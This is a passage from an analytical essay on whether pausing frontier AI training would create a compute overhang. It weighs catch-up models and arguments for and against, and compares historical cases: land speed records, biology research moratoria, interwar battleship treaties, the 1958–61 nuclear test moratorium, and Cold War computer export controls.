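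How far demand falls probably depends on how long people expect the pause to last. For a year or two, existing orders and building projects would sustain growth. The author asked the commenters whether they expected budgets to keep rising smoothly through a ten-year pause, and nobody in the thread gave a good reason to think they would. The formula is therefore least reliable for long pauses, where it gives its most alarming results.

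### How fast developers could catch up

A 91-fold backlog would take time to clear, so capability would not rise 91-fold on the day the law changes. Suppose the effective compute developers could have reached without the pause keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, the combined rate for hardware and algorithms, and their actual systems start 91 times behind. If the effective compute of those systems then grows ninefold a year, the gap halves every year and closes in 6.5 years. If it grows 45-fold a year, the gap shrinks tenfold each year and closes in just under two years.

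If *k* is the speed of progress after the pause divided by the speed before it, with both speeds measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute per year, then making up for a pause of *T* years takes *T*/(*k* − 1) years. In the two examples, *k* is about 1.5 and 2.5. Making up three lost years within one year would require progress four times as fast as before the pause, and doing it in three months would require progress thirteen times as fast.

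Construction would slow companies down after a pause if they had to build the machines first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes data centres that draw more than a gigawatt as multi-year projects. Meta's Hyperion, for instance, has a lead time of four to five years, and a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two. But these lead times would delay only what companies had not built during the pause. Under a cap on training runs, they would have kept building data centres to serve customers, and could switch some of them to training within weeks. It is unclear how many, because a site designed for inference may lack the fast connections between chips that a single very large training run needs.

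After a pause, developers would also have less practice with large training runs. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on the cruxes of overhang, thinks a developer would do better at a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about twenty times the estimate for Grok 4, if it had done one of 10²⁷ the year before, although he can't say how much better. He thinks progress would then fall somewhere between full catch-up and resuming at the old rate, but says he doesn't know where.

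One of his test questions is how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they became about 80 times better in the four years before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the 2018 model would have got roughly an eightieth of the benefit from the same chips. Money and hardware alone would not have produced GPT-4 four years early. This offers limited reassurance about a pause, because researchers could keep improving algorithms on small models throughout and would lack only the experience of making those methods work at full size.

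Stein-Perlman also lists ways AI progress feeds on itself. Better models earn revenue, attract investors and skilled staff, produce useful data and help with research. A pause weakens all of these effects, which makes full catch-up less likely. However, researchers who know they will get no more compute for years may look harder for radically more efficient methods, some of which might also work well on large clusters later. Stein-Perlman is sceptical of this, because developers already have strong reasons to look for such methods.

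### How the cap would end

If a cap is stable and nobody can evade it, developers never get the extra computing power that would cause a jump. They might still eventually build very dangerous systems within the limit, through better algorithms and heavier use of inference. The overhang argument therefore depends on politics as well as engineering. Stein-Perlman thinks a sudden end to a cap is plausible but far from inevitable. A cap might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it in alarm at a rival's progress, as Sputnik alarmed the United States. He advises anyone designing a cap to decide in advance what follows it, such as a limit that rises step by step or safety tests for large runs.

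Belrose objected that even an orderly phase-out would release computing power faster than it would have arrived without a pause. That is true of any phase-out that ends back on the old trend. To make up three lost years over the following six, progress has to run at 1.5 times its old speed, however smoothly the ceiling rises. A government could avoid this by raising the ceiling at the old speed and never letting developers catch up to the old trend. Developers would then always be held below what they could do, which would give them a permanent reason to cheat or lobby for repeal.

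The temptation to break a pause may grow as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that both sides respect. At the start, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After 24 months of compliance it needs only 5.74 months, and doubling the assumed length of the final stretch of AI development barely changes that figure. The 12 months is an assumption, so the useful result is that the catch-up time roughly halves. Inspectors would then have about half as long to notice a breach, and each side would have more reason to fear one.

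Some supporters of a pause answer that all this describes a failed pause. A proper one, they say, would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only when there was broad agreement that continuing was safe. Such a pause would leave no backlog, but it would be far harder to negotiate than a cap on training runs, and Belrose's argument was about the pauses that governments might actually adopt.

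### Whether late, fast progress is worse than steady progress

If a jump does follow a pause, Stein-Perlman asks how much better two years of steady progress would be than two years of none followed by the same progress all at once. Altman and Belrose argue for steady progress because it gives researchers and the public more time with each generation of models. Jeffrey Heninger, who looked for precedents in other technologies, repeats this argument in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. Time probably also becomes more valuable as systems approach the dangerous level, because by then it is clearer what the dangerous systems will look like.

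However, if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause gives everyone at least the extra months until it ends. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that many people who worry about overhang already expect the last stretch before dangerous AI to be short, perhaps a couple of years. For them, a pause would shorten the time with advanced models only if developers worked through the backlog faster than that, in months or a year at most, which the author thought unlikely.

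*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the period from AI that fully automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, but research has diminishing returns to compute, so quadrupling it only doubles the pace. As a rough comparison, suppose developers halt all capability research for two years at the start of this period while compute keeps growing. They restart with 16 times the compute and four times the pace, and by the model's equations they then make the same progress in about 6.5 months. The end point arrives 12.5 months later than it would have without the pause, a delay of about half the pause's length.

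The pause makes the final stretch much faster, leaving researchers 6.5 months with systems beyond the starting level instead of 18. But it also gives them 24 months with the systems that existed when it began. If a month with the stronger systems is worth *w* months with the older ones, the steady path is worth 18*w* and the paused path 24 + 6.5*w*, which are equal when *w* is about 2.1. So the pause is better only if researchers learn less than about twice as much in a month with the stronger systems as in a month with the older ones.

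This calculation omits, among other things, the public's need to adapt and the possibility that a month near the end may be worth far more than a month near the beginning. The growth rates and the returns to research are also assumptions. But the calculation shows that the disagreement is about *w*. Belrose would put it high, since she thinks alignment research without up-to-date models is close to worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it low, since they argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that nobody is close to knowing how to grow an AI that reliably cares about what its designers want, and that growing more AIs sooner does not bring that knowledge.

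Progress in this model accelerates even without a pause, because better AI speeds up the research. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to cover the rest. After the two-year halt, the second half would take about six weeks. Even three months is little time to discover a fault, understand it and correct it. If the end of AI development looks anything like this, the slow succession of slightly better systems that Belrose relies on would be missing when it mattered most, with or without a pause.

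Developers could also use the extra chips for safety. One developer in Gan's model does this, following its original path a year late. If it devotes the waiting year and all the spare compute afterwards to safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, provided that this research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan's fitted value. The 75 per cent is a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not offer any of these numbers as estimates. The plan would also badly hurt the developer's business, since customers would get no computing power for thirty months, and it would require a rule that still governed how developers divided their chips after the pause ended.

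## Earlier technologies that were stopped and restarted

Wars, treaties and laws have interrupted progress in many earlier technologies, so one can check whether it jumped when the interruption ended. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for such jumps in 2023. He summarized his answer as "No", although he found one near match and had not looked at arms treaties.

### Heninger's search

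In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Heninger treats each technology as having an important input that improves separately, as engines do for fast cars and chips do for AI. A case counts as overhang only if something outside the technology stops it while the input keeps improving, and the technology then grows unusually fast because of the better input. A case where progress stops because the engineering became difficult provides little evidence about bans.

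He took several hundred graphs from AI Impacts' own 21 case studies, most of which chart record performance, and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. The database has 135 entries, most of which give a product's average cost and the quantity produced over time. He first looked for graphs that showed steady growth, a flat stretch and then a steep climb back to the earlier trend, and only then asked what had caused the pattern. He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised.

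Many graphs had no clear trend to return to. In many others, growth paused and then resumed at the old rate or a slower one. Jumps followed accelerating growth more often than they followed a pause.

His closest match was the land speed record, the highest average speed anyone has driven over a measured kilometre or mile. It rose from 134 mph in 1922 to about 369 mph in August 1939. It then rose only once, to 394 mph in 1947, before Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at just over 407 mph in 1963. In October 1964, two half-brothers, Walt and Art Arfons, built competing jet cars that reached 413 and then 434 mph (Connecticut Public, 2024). Breedlove passed 600 mph in November 1965. The record rose about 14 mph a year between the wars and about 85 mph a year from 1963 to 1965, six times as fast.

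Heninger's explanation fits the overhang argument. The Second World War turned industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet engine for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. The record did not fully catch up with the interwar trend, which would have reached about 725 mph by late 1965, and it then stalled again. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, which relies on unverified figures from Wikipedia, finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress if it treats all the records as one straight trend. If it divides them into several trends, it finds that the jet cars of the 1960s produced jumps of 12 and 13 years.

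The case is weaker than it looks, because the war accounts for only six of the 24 years. John Cobb, who held the 1939 record, beat it in 1947 in much the same car, and his new record stood for 16 years of peace. Further progress required a new kind of engine, and no one had banned record attempts. Record cars were also a hobby for a few rich enthusiasts and their sponsors. Heninger himself suspects that if land speed had mattered more, someone would have built a jet car sooner and the curve would have been smoother.

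The graph for fibre optics, which plots data rate multiplied by the distance a signal travels, best fits the overhang pattern. Progress paused and then returned fully to the old trend, but nobody had interrupted it. Each earlier generation of cable had needed one big design change, while the fourth needed three that worked only together, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators show similar pauses between designs. Heninger reasonably rejects both as precedents for a ban. They do show that progress can return fully to trend once a missing piece arrives, which is relevant to the older argument about software arriving late, when hardware is already plentiful.

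Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, fits the legal pattern Heninger was looking for, since the government banned a product and then legalised it again. Industry in general became more efficient in those years, and other countries kept making alcohol. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban, so he compared consumption instead. People drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. But the Depression had also made people poorer, and drinking habits had changed. Consumption is a poor measure of how efficiently distillers could make whisky, so the case provides very little evidence either way.

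The cost of building American nuclear reactors fell quickly in the mid-1960s, then rose as safety rules tightened. If the trend from 1963 to 1966 had continued, reactors would now be a million times cheaper than they are, but supporters of nuclear power who want lighter rules hope for only about a tenfold fall. Heninger concludes from this that even enthusiasts do not expect anything like an overhang. Four years of data are far too few for such an extrapolation, as he partly concedes, and reactors cannot cost less than their concrete and steel. One of his readers replied that several generations of better reactor designs already exist and that builders have hardly used them. Nobody has lifted the rules, so neither side's prediction has been tested.

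### Why he found so little, and what he could have missed

Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls speculative. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely. The coalition that won it is usually still there when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it has become poorer. Second, like other sceptics of overhang, he expects a ban to drive away investors and staff. Third, also like them, he expects it to slow progress in the input technology by removing a customer. The size of this slowdown depends on the size of the customer. Makers of fast cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines, but AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

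The first explanation may be overstated. Heninger cites a study of closely decided state referendums, which found that about 40 per cent of the policies that won were still in force a century later. That is a remarkably high share, but about 60 per cent had gone, most of them within a few decades, and a pause on AI that lasted twenty years would still be temporary.

The bigger difficulty is that this kind of search needs technologies that somebody stopped from outside and then fully released. If such releases are very rare, finding no jumps provides little evidence about what would happen after one. For example, if a jump follows half of all such releases and the collections contain only three releases, there is a one in eight chance of finding no jumps. Heninger does not count how many of his several hundred graphs show such a release, so the reader cannot tell how surprising his result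 is.

His graphs could also hide short interruptions. A seven-month ban doesn't show up in yearly data, and a ban in one country may barely affect a worldwide series. Average cost and record performance also don't measure quantity, so they wouldn't show a rush to build many more of something that has hardly improved.

Arms limits are the most obvious gap. Governments have agreed to stop building or testing particular weapons, kept the laboratories and shipyards that make them, and later dropped the limits. Heninger had not considered the naval treaties of the 1920s until a reader suggested them. He then looked at the total tonnage of the great powers' fleets and saw a possible surge in the US navy and perhaps in Italy's. He gave up on the data after the person who writes the naval history site *Naval Gazing* persuaded him that they were unreliable. He doubted that anyone had figures accurate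 to within a factor of two, and he also argued that fleet size mostly reflects how threatened a country feels. Individual ships and nuclear tests are easier to count than total tonnage.

### Two research moratoria

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about what might escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. This request was narrower than the temporary ban on all recombinant DNA experiments that Heninger describes. The academy had no power to enforce it, but scientists complied.

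The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with rules that still ruled out the most dangerous experiments and set containment requirements for the rest according to their risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. Heninger points out that the research is still more restricted than it was before 1974, when there were no such rules.

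Work grew quickly after the halt. By 1978 scientists had bacteria producing human insulin, and US regulators approved it for sale in 1982. It is hard to call this catch-up growth, because the technique was about a year old when the halt began and had no established trend to return to. The halt also lasted only seven months, too short for a large backlog to build up. The riskier experiments restarted last because they needed special laboratories and weakened bacteria that scientists first had to develop.

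The second moratorium began in October 2014, when the US government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread between mammals. The government also asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The halt affected 21 projects at first, and the NIH later exempted 10 of them. During the halt, reading and making DNA kept getting cheaper, so the tools for this research kept improving.

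In December 2017 the government lifted the halt and replaced it with a special review of any proposed study likely to produce a more dangerous potential pandemic virus. There was no visible surge, and only three projects went through that review in the first few years. Critics say that officials defined the risky work too narrowly, so this number may understate how much of it went on, but it does not suggest that a large backlog was waiting. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new stop to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

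Both moratoria fit Heninger's view that rules usually follow a ban, so neither shows what happens when a ban ends and nothing replaces it. The work they covered also depended on public grants and a small number of specialists, and a funder can make those specialists follow a new rule much more easily than it could make a rival government follow one.

### Battleships from 1922 to 1937

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were planning ever larger battleships. They met in Washington with France and Italy and agreed in February 1922 to stop. The treaty, printed in full in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches in calibre. It also limited the total tonnage of replacement battleships to 525,000 each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan,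 and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Tonnage was measured as "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped but without fuel.

With a few exceptions, nobody could start a replacement battleship for ten years. The United States had to scrap ships already under construction, including six of the South Dakota class. Each would have displaced 43,200 tons, according to the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command. Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the ban through 1936, again with exceptions for France and Italy.

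Navies shifted their effort to ships that the Washington treaty limited less. The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns and set no limit on their number, so navies built large cruisers up to the size limit. According to the text reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the United States planned 15 of these heavy cruisers totaling 150,000 tons, or exactly 10,000 tons each. The London treaty then capped their number too, at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

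The Washington treaty set separate tonnage limits for aircraft carriers, but countries had room to build more before reaching them. It also let each country convert two large warships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers (fast capital ships with lighter armour) into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan made similar conversions. The treaty did not count ships of 10,000 tons or less as carriers, a gap that the London treaty closed.

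Battleship design continued during the holiday. The first American battleships built after it came out of "a long series of designs" made while building was forbidden, according to Haze Gray & Underway, a naval history site. Engines also improved. The South Dakota class would have had 60,000 horsepower and a speed of 23 knots, whereas Britain's first battleships after the holiday had 110,000 horsepower, reached 28 knots and were about 6,000 tons lighter. The navies could use better methods straight away within the size limit, as AI developers could under a ceiling on the FLOP of a training run.

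Japan's plans show how much the expected end of the limit mattered. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018) describes sketches for a 1929 conference of Japanese naval designers that stayed within 35,000 tons. In 1934 and 1935, as Japan prepared to leave the treaties, its designers drew up 24 versions of a battleship, ranging from 49,000 to 68,000 tons. Navypedia, an online encyclopaedia of warships, reports that they had settled the main features by October 1935, more than a year before the limits lapsed. Japan also enlarged several naval shipyards and installed heavy lifting equipment.

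The treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal. Japan gave it in December 1934, so everyone knew that the limits would end on 31 December 1936. By January 1936 Britain had a schedule for ten new battleships, which Navy General Board sets out year by year. Britain started two, King George V and Prince of Wales, on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so, and three more within eight months, according to Naval Gazing's *The King George V class*. The United States began one in October and Japan began Yamato in November. The three countries started seven battleships in 1937, having started only two, both British, between the Washington treaty and the end of 1936.

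The limits ended differently for different countries. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 that kept the 35,000-ton ceiling and lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches. The gun limit depended on the other Washington treaty powers accepting it too, as the copy in the National Library of New Zealand shows. Japan refused in March 1937, so the Americans put 16-inch guns on the ships they were about to build, which they had designed to take either size, according to History of War's *North Carolina class battleships*. A second escape clause let the signatories build bigger ships if another country did. They invoked it on 31 March 1938 and later raised the ceiling by 10,000 tons, which allowed the Iowa class described in Naval Gazing's *The Iowa Class*.

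| Battleship or class | Construction began | Standard tons | Largest guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota class, US (cancelled) | 1920 | 43,200 | 16-inch |
| Nelson class, Britain | 1922 | about 34,000 | 16-inch |
| King George V, Britain | January 1937 | about 37,000 | 14-inch |
| North Carolina, US | October 1937 | 35,000 as designed | 16-inch |
| Yamato, Japan | November 1937 | about 64,000 | 18.1-inch |
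| Iowa, US | 1940 | 45,000 as designed | 16-inch |

Yamato was 1.8 times the size the treaties had allowed ten months earlier, but smaller than the trend before 1922 would have predicted. The American battleship Delaware, begun in 1907, displaced 20,000 tons, and the South Dakota class of 1920 would have displaced 43,200, an increase of about 1,800 tons a year. Another seventeen years at that rate would have produced ships of about 73,500 tons. The comparison is rough, because navies measured displacement differently before the treaty, and canals and docks might have stopped the growth sooner. By AI Impacts' measure, there was no jump beyond the old trend, though Japan recovered about two thirds of the growth it had missed in a single step. The guns were also an old idea, since both Britain and Japan had been planning ships with 18-inch guns before the Washington conference.

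The countries whose ceiling rose in steps did not make that leap. Their ships of 1937 were smaller than the South Dakotas, and even the Iowas were only slightly larger. This is weak evidence for a staged exit, because American designers also had to fit their ships through the Panama Canal, and Britain wanted many ships quickly, which favoured a modest design.

Evasion made the transition less sudden elsewhere. According to *The Treaty Battleships*, an article on an enthusiast's website, Germany and Italy built battleships of more than 40,000 tons and declared them to be 35,000. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020), Japan hid its work so well that US naval intelligence assumed ships of 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns and did not learn the true figures until after the war. The Americans did respond to reports of Japanese building, but they relied on a tonnage estimate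 that was nearly a third too low. Rogers's *Devlopment of the World's Fastest Battleships* describes how the US Navy went ahead with a 45,000-ton design while the limit was still 35,000.

The burst of new construction produced ships slowly. King George V took nearly four years to complete. Britain had also lost so much of its capacity to make heavy armour during the holiday that it bought some from Czechoslovakia in the late 1930s. Heninger expects this effect when a ban removes an input's main customer, and almost nobody but navies buys battleship armour. Steel, engines and electrical equipment had plenty of other buyers and kept improving.

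By the time the new battleships were ready, carriers mattered more, and American carrier aircraft sank Yamato in April 1945. The United States built most of its huge 1945 carrier fleet because it was at war, and it would have built many ships whatever the treaties had said. This counts against the view of one of Heninger's readers, who treated that fleet as the real overhang. The treaties may have sped up carrier development in the 1920s by making large hulls available for conversion and leaving little else to spend battleship money on. If so, the most important result of limiting battleships was faster progress in carriers, which the negotiators regarded as secondary. The Washington treaty classed all existing carriers as experimental.

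### Nuclear tests from 1958 to 1962

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty or inspectors. Each government said that it would refrain if the others did. The moratorium covered only explosions, so all three could keep designing and building weapons.

All three countries hurried to test before the deadline or soon after it. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the last seven weeks before the deadline, and the Soviet Union carried out its final two in the first days of November. By official counts, the three countries conducted 116 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as in 1957.

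| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 |

At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, though it did not resume testing. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, carried out small experiments with nuclear material that released almost no nuclear energy. The US Navy put a new warhead into service on its Polaris missiles in 1960. Engineers had added a mechanical safety device that they could not fully test, and they later found that it could jam and stop the warhead from exploding. So the moratorium slowed the checking of weapons more than their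 production.

In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to resume nuclear testing. He told his weapons scientists but not the other governments. The Soviet Union announced the decision on 31 August and set off the first explosion the next day. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later, but it had let its preparations for atmospheric tests lapse and could not resume them until April 1962. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961, more than in any earlier year.

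By one reasonable measure, the three countries fully made up for the tests they skipped during the moratorium. At the 1957 rate of 55 a year, they would have carried out about 156 tests in the 34 months they missed. In the 16 months after the restart they carried out 246, compared with about 73 at the 1957 rate. The surplus of 173 slightly exceeds the 156 they skipped. This result depends on the baseline, and 1958 is a poor one because governments rushed to bring tests forward that year. If testing would have kept growing without the moratorium, as it had for most of the decade, the burst made up only part of the loss.

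The explosive power rose even more. The Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 released roughly 220 megatons, compared with fewer than 30 in all earlier Soviet tests. That was about half the total energy released by all countries' atmospheric tests to date. Tsar Bomba, dropped in October 1961, accounted for about 50 megatons. The largest earlier explosion was an American one of 15 megatons in 1954, and the largest Soviet one before the moratorium was about 3.

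Tsar Bomba was partly a leap in capability for the Soviet Union, but it didn't need a new principle, since a hydrogen bomb can be made much bigger by adding fuel and stages. Its designers finished it within about four months of Khrushchev's decision, but they drew on a project for a very large bomb that had begun in 1956. It weighed about 27 tonnes, far too much for any missile of the time, and released less energy for its weight than the largest bomb the Americans already had in service. Its test after the moratorium was therefore more a delayed demonstration of size than the result of a discovery made during the pause.

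American testing supports the same conclusion. The 1962 Pacific tests released about 38 megatons, close to the 36 released in the 1958 Pacific series. The 1962 tests helped the laboratories improve their missile warheads and learn what nuclear explosions do at high altitude, work that the halt had delayed. But the laboratories did not turn three years of calculations and untested designs into weapons several times as good within a year.

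The surge was also short. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. This time the US military supported the treaty only if the country stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and for years the government paid for aircraft, crews and an island base to make that possible. That readiness was itself an overhang, which the Americans created deliberately because they had seen the disadvantage of restarting more slowly than a rival.

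### Whether the two bursts weaken his conclusion

The arms limits weaken the claim that no good example of overhang exists. Agreements stopped both battleship building and nuclear testing, and both restarted abruptly and then ran far above their earlier pace. Heninger's narrower expectation, that capability seldom returns quickly to its old trend, holds up better. The battleship Yamato came nearest to that trend but fell somewhat short even on a generous reading, and it was one country's design. The largest American ships were only slightly bigger than those the US Navy had begun in 1920.

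Heninger's explanations also fit the two bursts. He expects little overhang when a ban scares off investors and staff and when the law is never fully lifted. Governments kept paying for weapons laboratories and naval designers throughout, so few of these specialists had reason to leave. The Washington treaty had an end date, and any one government could end the test moratorium at any time. Each country also had a rival to fear, which gave it a reason to spend heavily as soon as the restriction ended. None of this was true of recombinant DNA, where scientists had asked for the halt themselves and helped write the rules that replaced it.

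An AI pause could resemble either group. A national licensing rule that officials relax as safety tests improve would be closer to the biology cases. An agreement between the United States and China with a withdrawal clause would be closer to the naval treaties, and both sides would probably have chips, staff and plans ready for when it ended.

A burst of spending after a pause would also raise capability more directly in AI than the bursts of 1937 and 1961 did in weapons. A hundred extra nuclear tests did not make a bomb a hundred times better, and an extra battleship did not improve the others. But when developers put a hundred times as much compute into one training run, they expect a better model, and they can use scaling laws to estimate roughly how much better. The increase could also come sooner, because a training run on existing chips takes months, while the battleship King George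 V took almost four years to build.

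## Export limits on computers and encryption, 1949 to the 2000s

The naval treaties and the nuclear test moratorium limited weapons, but Western governments also limited computers by controlling who could buy them. During the Cold War they kept the fastest machines from the Soviet bloc and China. Afterwards the United States limited the speed of the computers its companies could sell to Russia, China and India without a licence, and raised that limit nearly a thousandfold in eight years. If lifting a limit on computing power causes a jump, one of those increases might have produced one.

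### How CoCom decided what to embargo

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, ran the Cold War embargo. The United States, Britain and France agreed on its framework in November 1949, and by 1953 CoCom included most of Western Europe, Canada, Turkey and Japan. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement with no treaty basis and no power to punish anyone.

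CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods. The industrial list covered dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and computers were among its most frequent entries. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive industrial goods to Communist countries without the committee's permission. They could sell other goods on the list in fixed quantities, or freely if they monitored how the buyer used them. Members revised the lists every few years, mostly to update technical descriptions as technology advanced.

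A company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer asked its own government, which took the request to a committee that met weekly in Paris. Any member could block a request, but few did. In 1974 the committee considered 1,380 requests and refused 12. In 1977 it refused 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. These figures understate the embargo's effect, because governments often settled awkward cases privately or never submitted them.

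Computers accounted for $168 million of the exceptions approved in 1977, well over half the total value. Time magazine reported that the Soviet airline Aeroflot had bought two American Univac computers in 1975 for about $5 million each. At that price, $168 million would have bought about 34 machines for all the Communist countries combined.

Commercial rivalry also affected which computers could be exported. In 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He changed his mind nine months later, but a French company got the contract. According to the historian Frank Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States kept Britain in CoCom by letting it sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans persuaded their partners to stop allowing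 exceptions, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

### Soviet computers under the embargo

Soviet engineers at first designed their own computers. The best, the BESM-6 of the late 1960s, came close to the Western state of the art. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a popular history, Soviet officials concluded from it that home-grown technology could approach the West's but not overtake it. They decided to copy a proven Western design instead, IBM's System/360, a family of compatible mainframes introduced in 1964. The project, called Ryad, was meant to put 35,000 computers into use across the Warsaw Pact by 1980.

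The first Ryad machines appeared in the early 1970s, about eight years after IBM announced the computers they copied. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* also covers later models patterned on IBM's System/370, which was introduced in 1970. Those copies appeared in the late 1970s. Copying therefore kept the Soviet Union seven or eight years behind in mainframes. The embargo could not prevent the copying, because engineers could learn a great deal from manuals and a few sample machines.

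In *Soviet Computer Technology* (March 1985), the CIA judged that the Soviet Union had little prospect of catching up. The causes it listed included factories that put production quotas ahead of quality and managers who gained nothing by taking risks with new technology. Design institutes worked separately from factories, so engineers sometimes had to redesign a product to suit the plant that would make it. Some officials also feared that people might use computers against the state.

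Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, also emphasises differences in institutions, investment and how people used computers. Soviet leaders began to reassess the value of computing only in the late 1950s, and he thinks they took another dozen years to come close to the Western view, a delay that cannot be blamed on CoCom.

The embargo probably made the lag worse, especially for the fastest machines, which the Soviet Union could neither buy freely nor build well. Time reported that Soviet computers were furthest behind in speed, and Cain finds that the controls were strictest for the fastest machines. But those machines are also the hardest to design and manufacture, so Soviet computers might have lagged most in speed even without the embargo. The years after the embargo are a better test. In 1998, observers still put Russia 3 to 10 years behind the West, and its computer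 makers had American processors but lacked money and customers. The collapse of the Soviet economy makes the comparison imperfect, but the continued lag suggests that access to Western chips was not the main thing missing.

### Measuring the limit in MTOPS

CoCom closed in March 1994. Thirty-three countries formed a looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in 1996. Its members agree on which arms and dual-use goods deserve special scrutiny. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002, wrote and enforced the computer limits.

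The rules measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This rating depends heavily on processor speed and leaves out how quickly the processors fetch data from memory or exchange results, which often determines how long a real calculation takes. Experts who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

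From January 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Companies needed no licence to sell to Western Europe and Japan, which were in tier 1, but could sell almost nothing to tier 4 countries such as Iran. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. At first, civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the limit for military buyers was 2,000.

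The table traces the limit over time, using *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (a 1993 news report), the Bureau of Export Administration (1994), the Federal Register (1999) and the Bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Figures for the other steps come from GAO. The first two rows describe general rules and are only roughly comparable with the rest.

| Rule or announcement | Limit in MTOPS | What it governed | Multiple of its previous level |
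|---|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 194 | Ordinary computer exports | 15.5 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Legal definition of a supercomputer | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 | New system |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 | 3.0 |
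| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 | 2.2 |

Even the last figure equals only 1.9 × 10¹¹ operations a second, about one five-thousandth of the peak speed of a good 2023 AI chip, although the chip reaches that speed with less precise arithmetic.

In April 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations a second). *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the calculation. It multiplies each processor's peak speed in high-precision arithmetic by 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, or by 0.3 for any other kind, then adds up the results. A thousand ordinary processors at 5 billion operations a second each have a combined peak of 5 teraflops, so they count as 1.5 weighted teraflops, twice the starting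 limit of 0.75. The weights favoured ordinary chips over the specialised ones in traditional supercomputers. BIS had to raise this limit too, for example in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

### Why the limit kept rising

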